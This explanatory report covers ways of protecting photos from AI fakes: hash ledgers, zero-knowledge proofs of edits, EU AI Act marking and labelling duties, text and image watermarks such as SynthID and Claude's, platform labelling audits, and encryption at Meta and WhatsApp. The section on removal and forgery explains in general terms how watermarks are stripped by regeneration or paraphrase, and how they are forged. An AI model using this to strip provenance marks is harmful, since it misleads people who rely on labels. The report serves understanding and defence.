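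Suppose the team registered the hash of a photo on 6 January 2021. Years later, anyone with the file can compute its hash, find the same 64 characters in the ledger, and conclude that this exact file existed by that date, so nobody made or altered it later with a newer AI tool. This evidence becomes more useful as the tools improve.

A registered hash doesn't show when the photographer took the photo, because people can register an old file today. The ledger also can't check whether a picture is real, so it accepts the hash of a deepfake as readily as that of a news photo. Registration doesn't stop anyone from copying the image either.

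The order of entries can mislead. Say Marta posts her beach photo on 3 August, a stranger registers a doctored version on 4 August, and she registers her original on 10 August. The ledger correctly records that the fake was registered first. Marta could avoid this only by registering every photo before posting it, and a camera's signature would still be better evidence of which version was the original.

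Registering many photos needn't be expensive, because only one hash has to go on the ledger. Software can hash the photos' hashes together in pairs and repeat with the results until one hash is left. With 1,048,576 photos this takes 20 rounds, so the owner of any photo can prove that it was included by showing 20 other hashes.

IPTC tells publishers that they don't need a blockchain, and for most purposes that seems right. A time-stamping service is a simpler way to show that a file existed by a certain date, but it requires trusting one organisation, which could make mistakes, lose its key or shut down. A large public ledger is harder for any one organisation to alter. That protection matters more for an archive of an attack on a parliament, which people may dispute for decades, than it does for Marta.

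### When the photo itself is on the network

Most ledgers are too slow and costly to hold pictures, so a project like *78 Days* puts them on a separate storage network. Many such networks derive a file's address from its hash rather than from the computer that holds it, so anyone who has a copy can supply the file.

Keeping copies with several independent operators suits a historical archive because the copies would survive if one company closed its service. Ordinary storage depends on a single company. Nikon, for example, shut its older photo-storage site, Nikon Image Space, in October 2026 and will permanently delete anything users haven't downloaded by 15 April 2027.

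The same property is a danger for Marta. If she puts her beach photo on such a network and later wants it gone, she can delete her own copy and ask the other operators to delete theirs. But she may not know who they are, and the address keeps working if even one of them refuses. Using the network would make the photo easier for a stranger to get in five years' time without making it any harder to get today. Encrypting the photo first would limit who could view those copies, but only while the key stays secret.

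The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. As a general rule, it advises against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles. People in the EU can often demand that an organisation correct or erase their data, and the Board doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse. It warns that complying might mean deleting the whole blockchain if the designers didn't provide for erasure.

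The guidelines treat even a hash as possible personal data. The hash of Marta's photo doesn't show her face, and nobody can turn it back into the picture. But anyone who has the photo can compute the hash, find the entry, and learn when somebody registered it. A better design adds a long secret random number, r, before hashing:

entry = H(photo, r)

While Marta keeps the photo and r, she can reveal both to prove that the entry is hers. If she deletes r, the entry stays on the ledger as 64 meaningless characters, and people with copies of the photo can no longer connect it to the photo or to her. Deleting r does not remove those copies.

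### Proving an edit without showing the original

Signed and registered hashes match only the original file, but people mostly publish edited ones. Marta might crop a friend's child out of the corner of her beach photo. She could publish the original to prove that she changed nothing else, but then everyone would see the child.

A zero-knowledge proof offers a way out. It convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. In this case the statement is roughly:

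"I know a photo x such that the camera's signature on H(x) is valid, and cropping x in this way gives the published picture y."

The checker receives y, the camera's public key, a description of the crop and the proof, but never x.

Part of the method is to turn the edit into equations and check them all at once. Suppose the permitted edit halves the brightness of every pixel. If xᵢ is the original value of pixel i and yᵢ is the published value, then 2yᵢ − xᵢ should be 0 for every pixel. Three original pixels have the values 100, 60 and 40, and the published ones are 50, 30 and 35. The third is wrong, since 2 × 35 − 40 is 30. The checker picks random weights, say 3, 8 and 5, and asks for the weighted sum of the three results. It should be 0 but comes to 3 × 0 + 8 × 0 + 5 × 30 = 150, which exposes the change. Several errors could cancel out, but real systems draw the weights from such a large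 range that this practically never happens.

To keep x secret, the person making the proof first commits to it, which fixes the values without revealing them. Further cryptography lets the checker confirm the sum without seeing the pixels. The commitment has to come before the random weights, because otherwise a cheat could choose values for x that give 0.

*VerITAS* (Datta, Chen and Boneh, 2024) made this practical for full-size photos, whereas earlier systems could handle only much smaller images. The edit is fairly easy to prove, but proving that the hidden photo has the hash the camera signed takes much more computation, because common hash functions such as SHA-256 mix individual bits in ways that produce a huge number of equations. *VerITAS* uses a hash that is easier to prove, so cameras would have to start signing that kind of hash.

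Generating a proof for a 30-megapixel, 90-megabyte photo took a little over 13 minutes on rented computers and cost about 54 cents. Checking the proof took less than a second. A news agency could afford that for its main pictures, but 13 minutes is a long time for someone who wants to post a photo right away.

Someone also has to decide which edits to permit. Even a crop can mislead, for example by removing the police officer from a picture of a protester with raised hands. The proof shows which operation produced the published version, but viewers must judge for themselves whether that operation was fair. The proof also assumes that the camera's signature can be trusted. If the Z6 III had been able to produce signatures of the right kind, Horshack could have cropped his fake image of a flying pug and correctly proved that he had changed nothing else since the camera signed it.

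## The European marking rule: labels and watermarks on AI output

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark what their AI tools produce, whereas a camera that signs its photos helps to show that a picture is genuine. The same law now bans systems for making intimate deepfakes. The marking requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December to generators that were already on the market.

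### Who must mark and who must label

Article 50 puts separate duties on "providers", who develop an AI system or offer it under their own name, and "deployers", who use one professionally. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and make sure people can detect that the output is AI-made. Deployers must disclose deepfakes with a label that viewers can see or hear without special tools, so they can't rely on the provider's hidden mark.

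Suppose an advertising agency generates a picture of Marta, with her permission, on a beach she has never visited. The company behind the generator has to mark the file, and the agency has to add a visible label. If a classmate makes the same picture for fun and posts it, the company still has to mark the file, but the classmate doesn't have to label the picture, because the act exempts personal, non-professional use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explicitly extend this exemption to people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. Adding a required label doesn't make an illegal picture legal.

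The act's definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday one. It includes realistic objects, places and events, and the guidelines extend it to people who don't exist but plausibly could. A depiction of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't count, because nobody would believe it was real.

Providers don't have to mark standard editing or changes that leave the content substantially the same. The guidelines list minor cropping, red-eye removal and blurring a face as examples. Replacing a face, changing someone's body shape or generating speech in a particular person's voice does require a mark. Makers of obviously artistic or satirical works must still disclose deepfakes, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Deployers must label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and they don't have to label it if a person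 has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Uses that the law authorises for investigating crime are also exempt.

Companies outside the EU have to comply if people use their output in the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €60,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. These systems probably include Grok. Anyone can file a complaint.

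### The code of practice

Article 50 doesn't prescribe a marking technique, but a voluntary code does. Six independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Providers who sign it agree to use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, which is a backup in case a screenshot or an upload removes the metadata. IPTC points out that only Content Credentials currently meet the code's description of the metadata, although the code doesn't name them.

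Signatories also agree to preserve existing metadata marks on files that users feed into their tools, to forbid users from stripping metadata, and to offer a way to detect their marks. A friend who receives a suspicious picture of Marta may currently have to try each company's detector. By 2 February 2027, signatories must provide a common way to find the right detector.

Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but isn't conclusive proof of it. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them for the providers' section, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the open Flux models. Neither xAI nor its owner SpaceX is on the list, though the law applies to them too.

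### A hidden pattern in words

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and often has several good candidates for the next one. In a simple watermarking scheme, software uses a secret key and the previous word to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. It makes the green words slightly more likely, then splits the vocabulary again for the next word. Readers don't notice the change. Anyone with the key can repeat the splits and count the green words to check for the watermark.

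In text without the watermark, about half the words are green by chance. A 200-word text should therefore have about 100, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × ½ × ½) = √50 ≈ 7.07

If a text has 140 green words, the excess is (140 − 100) / 7.07, or about 5.7 standard deviations. The chance of getting at least 140 without a watermark is about 1 in 130 million. This calculation treats each word as an independent coin toss, which isn't quite true of text that repeats phrases.

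Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 14 of 20 words are green, the share is still 70%, but a human-written text has about a 1 in 17 chance of containing at least that many. Editing also weakens the evidence. If somebody rewrites the second half of the 200-word text, about 70 of the first 100 words are still green but only about 50 of the second 100, for a total of 120. A detector that flagged every 200-word text with at least 120 green words would wrongly flag about 0.3% of human-written ones, or 3,000 in every million.

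Anthropic uses a different method for Claude, based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the method changes only the source of the randomness used to choose words. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" 40%. Software would normally draw a random number between 0 and 1 and choose "overcast" if the number is below 0.6. In a simplified version of the watermark, the software calculates that number from the key and the last few words. "Overcast" still comes up 60% of the time over many sentences, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match the calculated numbers too often to be chance.

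A text watermark is carried by the choice between possible words, so it can't be added where only one word is right. Factual passages and computer code therefore contain less of it than other writing.

The green-word scheme changes the odds that a word is chosen, so it is more open than Anthropic's method to some critics' objection that a watermark must make writing worse by influencing word choice. Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, says that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The drafters settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and a two-line message in Marta's name would be well below it.

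### What a mark on Claude's text means

Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to Europe. Models launched since August have had the watermark from the start. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists many older models as well, but warns that some don't always mark text reliably. Supported image files get a Content Credential. Neither kind of mark identifies the user.

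A detected watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate a release they wrote. According to Anthropic, light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. The Commission's guidelines list AI translation among the uses that need no mark, so Anthropic marks more than they require. If Marta has Claude translate a letter she wrote, the watermark could suggest that she didn't write it.

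Anyone can check a file for Claude's Content Credentials, but the text detector is in private preview. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations can apply to use it. Marta would have to ask one of them to check a suspicious text for her.

### A hidden signal in pixels

Like protective perturbations, image watermarks rely on many small changes that add up. Imagine a secret list w of +1s and −1s, one for each of the 786,432 numbers in a 512 by 512 colour picture. Software adds the list to the picture, which changes each colour value by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. To look for the mark, it calculates

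s = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)

where the xᵢ are the picture's values, x̄ is their average and n is how many there are. In an unmarked picture, the secret signs have nothing to do with the content, so the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If the values typically differ from their average by 50, s will typically be within 50/√786,432, or about 0.06, of zero. In the marked picture s is close to 1, so the mark is easy to detect even though nobody can see it.

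This simple version breaks if someone shifts the picture by a single pixel, because the signs no longer line up. Google's SynthID uses trained neural networks instead. One network, E, hides a signal in the picture, and another, D, learns to detect it. In general terms, developers train such a pair to minimise

L = average over t of error(D(t(E(x)))) + λ × change(E(x), x)

Here x is a picture and t is a transformation such as cropping or compression. The first term is large when the detector misses the signal after a transformation, and the second is large when the signal is too visible. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. By training on many transformations, the networks learn to use a signal that survives ordinary handling, so the mark can remain after a screenshot.

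SynthID's detector checks only for SynthID's own watermark. If it finds none in a picture of Marta, the picture could still have come from a generator that uses a different watermark or none at all.

### Removal and forgery

Watermarks survive accidental damage better than deliberate attacks. Researchers have repeatedly removed invisible image watermarks, sometimes with ordinary generative models. A model that redraws a picture reconstructs its visible content and may lose the invisible signal, much as such models remove protective perturbations. Text watermarks usually survive a few changed words but not thorough paraphrasing, and Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes its mark. Developers can strengthen the signal, but this alters the picture or text more.

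Attackers can also use detectors to check whether an alteration has worked. That is a good reason to restrict access, but restrictions also keep out the people who receive fakes. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled all but one of those.

Forgery means putting an AI mark on genuine material. Researchers have shown that an attacker who studies enough marked output can sometimes imitate the pattern without knowing the key. An easier way is to have an AI tool make a trivial change to a real photo. If the tool marks everything it processes, the photo gets a valid mark. Someone caught on camera could then circulate that copy and claim that the whole scene was AI-generated. An unmarked original with an earlier date would be useful evidence against that claim.

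The law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", and IPTC says no existing technique meets all four requirements.

### Whether platforms show the marks

Most people will never run a detector, so they depend on platforms to read the marks and display a label. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded the same AI-generated video to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that it was AI-made, and it put the notice where viewers could easily miss it. Most of the platforms had evidently removed or ignored the video's metadata, though a test of one video can't show how often a platform fails to label AI content.

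Indicator ran a larger test of 516 posts over three weeks that autumn and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. For its March 2026 audit, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best at labeling them, but both missed some.

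According to a summary by IPTC, whether a platform labelled AI output varied with the company whose tools had made it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. LinkedIn also labelled all of Google's output, while Pinterest labelled Meta's but not Google's. Instagram labelled some of the images from Meta's own generator, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube labelled none of them.

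File formats explain much of this. OpenAI and Google put the information in Content Credentials, but in different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only the simpler one. Meta used an older metadata field that IPTC maintains. Instagram seemed to check only that field, and LinkedIn only Content Credentials. IPTC recommends that generators use both, which would be a fairly easy improvement. Only 4% of the Stolen Faces videos had TikTok's AI label, but using both formats wouldn't have helped much there, because nobody knows whether the tools that made the videos added any marks.

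All these tests took place before Article 50 applied, so they can't show whether the law has improved matters. It may not do much to improve labelling by platforms, because a platform that only hosts other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer. The guidelines only encourage such platforms to preserve marks and help users detect AI content. The provider of an AI generator can therefore comply fully, and Marta's friends may still see no label. According to IPTC, Indicator noted in its article on the March audit that coming laws in California and elsewhere would force platforms to label AI content properly.

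### Open models and unmarked files

The marking duty covers open-source AI systems as well as commercial ones, but not a bare model, which is the file of parameters that other developers build into a finished tool. The guidelines only encourage the makers of such models to add marks. If a separate program adds the watermark after the model makes a picture, someone running the model at home can leave that program out.

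Developers can make this harder by training the model itself to produce marked output, so that there is no separate program to leave out. The first draft of the code suggested this for open models, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. But people can fine-tune an open model, which may weaken the mark. WITNESS (2026) called for stronger requirements for open models when the code was in its second draft. Even strict requirements couldn't change the copies of Stable Diffusion and Flux that people have already downloaded, or the LoRAs they use with them.

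An unmarked picture may therefore be a genuine photo, the output of an open model, a fake made before the rule took effect, or a marked file that has lost its mark. If people get used to labels, they may start to trust unlabelled content. According to IPTC, Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, has warned that inconsistent labelling could have unexpected effects on trust.

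Marking can still help identify many fakes, because most people use the tools that are easiest to find. In an invented example, people make 900 fakes with popular apps that comply with the rule and 100 with open models that add no mark. If detectors find the mark in 80% of the first group, they identify 720 of the 1,000 fakes, but none from the open models. Nobody yet has good figures for the real shares. A classmate who makes a fake of Marta on impulse will probably use an app already on his phone. If the mark survives, it could help her show a teacher or a platform that the picture is AI-made, without having to find the original photo.

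## Meta and WhatsApp: what encrypted storage protects

Encryption can limit who gets hold of Marta's photo before anyone makes a fake, while a mark on AI output can help only afterwards. But companies use "encrypted" for several different arrangements, and some of them still let the company see the photo. Meta can train AI models on photos that people post publicly on Facebook and Instagram, but it can't see the photos they send each other on WhatsApp. WhatsApp profile pictures were much less protected than messages, and until the autumn of 2025 strangers could collect millions of them.

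### Who holds the keys

Encryption in transit protects a photo on its way from Marta's phone to a platform's server. The phone and the server agree on a temporary key, the phone encrypts the photo, and the server decrypts it on arrival, so the platform can see it. Someone listening in on a café's Wi-Fi gets only scrambled data.

Encryption at rest protects stored files. If a platform encrypts its disks, someone who steals one can't read it without the key, which the platform keeps elsewhere. The platform's software uses that key whenever somebody opens Marta's page, so it also decrypts her photo for a scraper. Phones encrypt their storage too, but the owner's passcode controls the key.

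With end-to-end encryption, the platform carries the photo without having a key to it. Marta and her friend can agree on a key without meeting. In a toy version of the usual method, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Marta picks a secret number, 3, raises 5 to that power to get 125, divides by 23 and sends her friend the remainder, 10. Her friend picks 4 as a secret number, gets 625, and sends back the remainder, which is also 4. Marta raises the 4 she received to the power of her secret number, 3, which gives 64 and a remainder of 18. Her friend raises 10 to the power 4, which gives 10,000 and the same remainder, so 18 is their shared key.

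Both now have the key 18, while the platform has seen only 5, 23, 10 and 4. It could work out secrets this small by trying every possibility, so real systems use enormous numbers. A dishonest platform could also swap in its own numbers and read everything they send. WhatsApp lets two people compare a code on their phones to rule this out.

| Encryption | Who holds the keys | Does it stop a thief? | A scraper? | The platform? | A recipient? |
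|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | The user's device and the platform's server | On the network, but not at either end | No | No | No |
| At rest on a server | The platform | Yes, if they take a disk without the key, but not if they log in as the user | No | No | No |
| End-to-end | The sender's and recipients' devices | Yes, unless they get into one of the devices | Yes | Yes | No |

A platform can also remove end-to-end encryption. Instagram offered end-to-end encrypted chats until 8 May 2026, but only to users who turned them on. Meta said that few had done so and suggested WhatsApp to anyone who wanted encrypted chats, according to Help Net Security's *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram*. Low use is weak evidence that people didn't care, because most users never change an optional setting. Instagram messages now have standard encryption, so Meta can access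 their content when needed, according to Euronews' *Instagram is dropping end-to-end encrypted chats. This is what is changing* (2026). TikTok doesn't encrypt its messages end to end either, according to Gioino's *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (2026).

Meta says it doesn't train AI on people's private messages with friends and family. WhatsApp's encryption backs up that promise because Meta doesn't have the key to read the messages, but Instagram users have to rely on the promise alone.

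### Meta's training on public posts

On 27 May 2025 Meta began training its AI models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union. It was already doing this in other regions, according to its announcement, *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025).

Encrypting every disk in Meta's data centres would not limit this training, because Meta has the keys. Unlike an outside scraper, Meta also does not have to get past a login wall.

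Meta's AI training covers photos, videos, captions and comments, including everything users have ever posted publicly, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a guide from Datenschutz Hamburg, the city's data protection regulator. PPC Land also lists avatars, stories and reels. A post counts as public if the user hasn't restricted who can see it. Meta excludes public posts from the accounts of EU users under 18.

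Meta also trains on what people ask its chatbot, Meta AI, and Datenschutz Hamburg notes that users can't object to that. In March 2026 the company clarified that it may train on private messages if someone in the chat shares them with its AI features. If Marta sends a friend an encrypted message and the friend shares it with Meta AI, Meta gets a readable copy.

Users can fill in a form to object to training on their public posts, without giving a reason. The objection covers only future training. Datenschutz Hamburg warns that nobody can currently remove the influence of data from a model already trained on it. If Marta objected on 1 September 2025, Meta could already have been using her beach photo for three months.

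Her objection also doesn't cover photos of her on other people's accounts. Suppose she appears in 40 public photos, 10 of them on her own account. Objecting takes those 10 out of future training, but for the other 30 she has to ask her friends to object or delete the photos. People without a Meta account can object to the use of data about them that Meta gets elsewhere, but the form for this asks for more details and supporting documents.

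Like the opt-out on X, an objection doesn't stop anyone from using Marta's public photos as reference inputs.

### The Cologne decision and its critics

According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, a consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia applied on 12 May 2025 for an injunction to stop the training before it began, and the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected the application on 23 May.

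EU data protection law, the GDPR, requires a legal basis for using personal data. One such basis is consent, but Meta relied on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require asking people first. The company must have a lawful aim, show that using the data is necessary for that aim, and not override the interests of the people concerned. Digital Watch's *German court allows Meta to use Facebook and Instagram data* reports that the judges accepted AI development as a legitimate interest and saw no equally effective method that would intrude less. They also gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public data.

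The court also rejected the association's argument that the training broke the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. Freshfields (2025), a law firm, calls the dismissal convincing and describes the safeguards Meta had developed since first proposing the training in 2024, including the right to object and technical measures to de-identify the data. De-identification probably protects people better in text than in photos, because removing Marta's name from a picture leaves her face in it.

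Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. The court had even allowed training on sensitive information that users had shared on the networks, such as details of people's health. Someone who posts about her own illness has arguably chosen to make it public, but that argument is much weaker if a friend posted about it.

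Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, set out broader objections in *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training*. The GDPR lets companies collect data only for specific purposes, and people who posted holiday pictures years ago did so to share them, not to help build AI. Companies should also use no more data than they need, which is hard to reconcile with taking every public post, whatever it contains. The regulator worried that users might not realise their old pictures were included.

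These are serious objections, and the Cologne decision didn't settle them for good. The court reached it in eleven days, in urgent proceedings, and regulators or courts elsewhere in the EU can still disagree. But the decision let Meta start training on schedule, and the posts would be hard to remove from its models even if a later ruling went against the company. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, considers the court's reasoning important for any company that wants to train AI on its users' data.

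### The law in 2026

On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed on a proposed GDPR article, 88bis, that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or run AI. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that AI companies often rely on this basis already, but that its legality has been disputed. The text is only the governments' negotiating position. The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and the final wording could differ from both.

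The privacy group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). It argues that the text would automatically put AI companies' interests above people's right to data protection, even for decades-old data and for people who have never used the companies' products. The governments' version refers to the right to object, but noyb points out that this right would apply anyway. Noyb's claim that companies could do almost anything with the data is probably too strong, since legitimate interest normally requires weighing both sides' interests. The worry is that the new article would decide the outcome in advance.

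Reports conflict on Germany's role. noyb writes that Germany supported the change, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position. Both could be right if Germany accepted the AI article but rejected the package for other reasons. Rudl mentions Germany's objections to the rules on cookies and to the lack of an impact assessment.

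A class action filed in Illinois on 4 September 2026 accuses Meta of using faces from Facebook and Instagram pictures to build facial recognition and generative AI without consent, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in PR Newswire's *Wexler Boley & Elgersma LLP Files Lawsuit Accusing Meta* (2026). Meta has asked a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss a case about facial data and AI training. Law360 reports that Meta argues, among other things, that having a financial services subsidiary exempts it from the state's biometric privacy law. If that argument succeeds, the court may never examine which photos Meta used.

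### Encrypted messages and visible faces

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end by default, but this encryption does not cover profile pictures. WhatsApp stores them on its servers and shows them to whomever the user's settings allow, which can be "everyone".

In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) tested how much a stranger could collect this way. The app checks which people in a phone's address book have an account by sending their numbers to WhatsApp. The researchers, most of them at the University of Vienna, generated 63 billion plausible phone numbers for 245 countries and checked those instead. They used one university server and five WhatsApp accounts, and made no attempt to hide. Each session could check about 7,000 numbers a second, so five could check the whole list in about three weeks.

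They found 3,546,479,731 accounts. Of the 3.46 billion accounts in their main count, 56.7%, or nearly 2 billion, had a profile picture that anyone could see. The share was 36% in the Philippines, 44% in the United States and at least 80% in some West African countries.

In a few hours, the researchers downloaded 77 million pictures, all for numbers beginning with +1, the code for the United States, Canada and some of their neighbours. Face-detection software found a face in 66% of a random sample of 500,000, which suggests that about 51 million of the pictures include faces. Some of those faces will belong to a child, a partner or a film star rather than the account holder. Unlike most scraped photos, these came with phone numbers. Gegenhuber and colleagues warn that someone could build a "reverse phone book" that finds a person's number from their face. A fraudster could also use the picture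 to make a fake and the number to send it to the person shown.

None of this required breaking WhatsApp's encryption, and the researchers read no messages. Profiles don't have to be this exposed. The messaging app Signal encrypts a user's name and picture with a key that the user's app shares only with certain contacts, so Signal itself can't see them.

Meta was slow to respond. Gegenhuber and colleagues first reported the weak limits in September 2024 and sent two more reports the following spring. Meta closed one of these as "not applicable". It arranged a call only at the end of August 2025, days before the researchers planned to publish. After that it took the problem seriously, and by early October the researchers' tests confirmed that the fixes worked.

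The main fix counts how many different accounts a user has looked up. If Marta's phone checks the same 200 contacts every day, it makes 73,000 checks a year but covers only 200 accounts. A scraper that makes 73,000 checks covers 73,000 accounts, so WhatsApp can stop it without affecting Marta. WhatsApp also limited how many public profile pictures one user can view over time, except those of business accounts.

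These limits work against bulk collection, but a classmate who has Marta's number can still save her picture if she shows it to everyone. She would do better to restrict it to her contacts. The limits also can't recover data that others have already collected. The Vienna team deleted its data, but it couldn't rule out that somebody else had collected similar data less openly. Such data stays useful for a long time. About half the phone numbers in a Facebook leak published in 2021 were still active on WhatsApp.

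WhatsApp described what the researchers gathered as "basic public information that people have made available to 'everyone'". That accurately describes the setting, but many people who chose it were probably thinking of acquaintances, not a computer checking every phone number in the world.

### More viewers, more risk of a leak

End-to-end encryption doesn't protect a photo from the people who receive it. Suppose each viewer leaks it with probability p. Each then keeps it private with probability 1 − p, and all n viewers do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

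1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance of a photo getting out through any one viewer, is 0.1%, the overall chance is about 1% for 10 viewers, 26% for 300 and 99% for 5,000. Marta would therefore run about a 26% risk by showing a photo to all 300 followers of her private account, even though it may feel safe because she trusts almost all of them. Sharing it with 30 of them would reduce the risk to 3%.

The 0.1% is invented. Nobody knows the real rate, and it surely differs between a birthday picture and an intimate one. The formula also assumes that viewers act independently. In a school, one pupil's leak may encourage others, so leaks can cluster. If p stays the same for each person, clustering lowers the chance of any leak at all. In the extreme case where either all 300 viewers leak the photo or none does, that chance is only 0.1%.

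Some viewers are also more likely to leak a photo than others. If nine of Marta's ten friends each have a 0.1% chance of leaking it and the tenth has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one of them does is about 21%. Leaving out the tenth friend would reduce that risk far more than leaving out any of the others.

### Encrypted photos on ordinary platforms

Researchers have tried to let people use a normal photo service without showing it their photos. Ordinary encryption hides the photos, but it makes every picture look like random noise. The service therefore can't make previews or resize anything, and the owner can't find a picture by looking through the album.

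*P3* (2013) describes a way to split a photo into a public part, which the platform stores, and a small secret part, which the user encrypts. The method relies on the JPEG format, which divides a picture into small blocks and describes each with 64 numbers, one for the block's average brightness and the rest for patterns within it. Most of these numbers are small, and the few large ones contain much of what people recognise in the picture.

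P3 splits a photo into a public part and a secret part. The secret part holds the average brightness and whatever portion of each other value goes beyond a threshold. With a threshold of 15, a value of 7 stays in the public part. A value of 40 becomes 15 in the public part and 25 in the secret part, and −40 becomes 15 and −25, so the public part doesn't reveal whether the original was positive or negative. A friend with the key can recombine the two parts even if the platform has resized the public one, and a prototype worked with Facebook.

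The public parts were unrecognisable to people, and the face-recognition software of the time failed on them. But three years later, *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) showed that neural networks trained on such pictures could often identify the people in them. The networks chose from a set of known people and didn't restore the photos, so they wouldn't directly give a forger Marta's face. Still, people who had uploaded pictures with P3, like users of protective perturbations, couldn't strengthen the protection on copies that others had already saved.

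Thumbnail-preserving encryption deliberately leaves a blurry version of the image visible. *Security Analysis of Thumbnail-Preserving Image Encryption and a New Framework* (2025) explains that the method scrambles each square block of pixels but keeps the block's average. For example, four pixels with the values 100, 60, 40 and 200 might become 30, 170, 90 and 110. Both sets average 100, so a thumbnail that shows each block as one pixel looks the same before and after encryption. Marta could pick out her beach album, while the platform would have only the thumbnail.

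Block size determines how much of a photo the platform can see. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, a 1,024-by-1,024 photo leaves a 64-by-64 thumbnail, which may be enough to recognise a face that fills the picture. Larger blocks hide more but make the album harder to use. The platform's compression can also change the scrambled pixels and spoil the decrypted photo.

P3 suggests that photo services could sell this kind of protection to customers who value privacy. A company that wants to train AI on its users' photos has an obvious reason not to offer it.

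Both methods eventually have to show the friend a normal picture. An app can block screenshots or delete a photo after one viewing, but it can't stop the friend from photographing the screen with a second phone. The copy will be a little worse than the original, but it may still be good enough for a generative model that works from a single reference photo.

### What encryption does prevent

Encryption stops a thief from copying the albums on Marta's phone while it is locked. Once she unlocks it, the phone decrypts her photos for her and any app with permission to see them. In November 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined Meta €805 million over this kind of access, as RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Verstéiss géint Dateschutz* (2026) reported. Facebook's Android app had a feature that looked through a phone's gallery and suggested pictures to post. The feature was on by default, and users granted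 access through a single permission that covered several functions.

*805 Mio. Euro Bußgeld gegen Meta Platforms Ireland* (Holzhofer, 2026) reports that about 20 million people in Italy were affected. The authority held that looking at the photos without specific consent broke the law whether or not any data left the phone, so the fine doesn't show that Meta copied the pictures or trained on them. Meta has 60 days to ask for separate consent and turn the feature off by default. Marta can also refuse the app access to her gallery, which encryption settings don't block.

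End-to-end encryption gives strong protection to photos that she keeps or shares only in encrypted form. Someone who breaks into the storage company's servers gets files they can't read. A crawler can't add the photos to a dataset like LAION-5B. The company has no key, so it can't train a model on them or hand over readable copies.

If Marta sends her beach photo to ten friends on WhatsApp instead of posting it, a stranger who wants to edit it or train a LoRA on it has to get it from her or from one of the ten.
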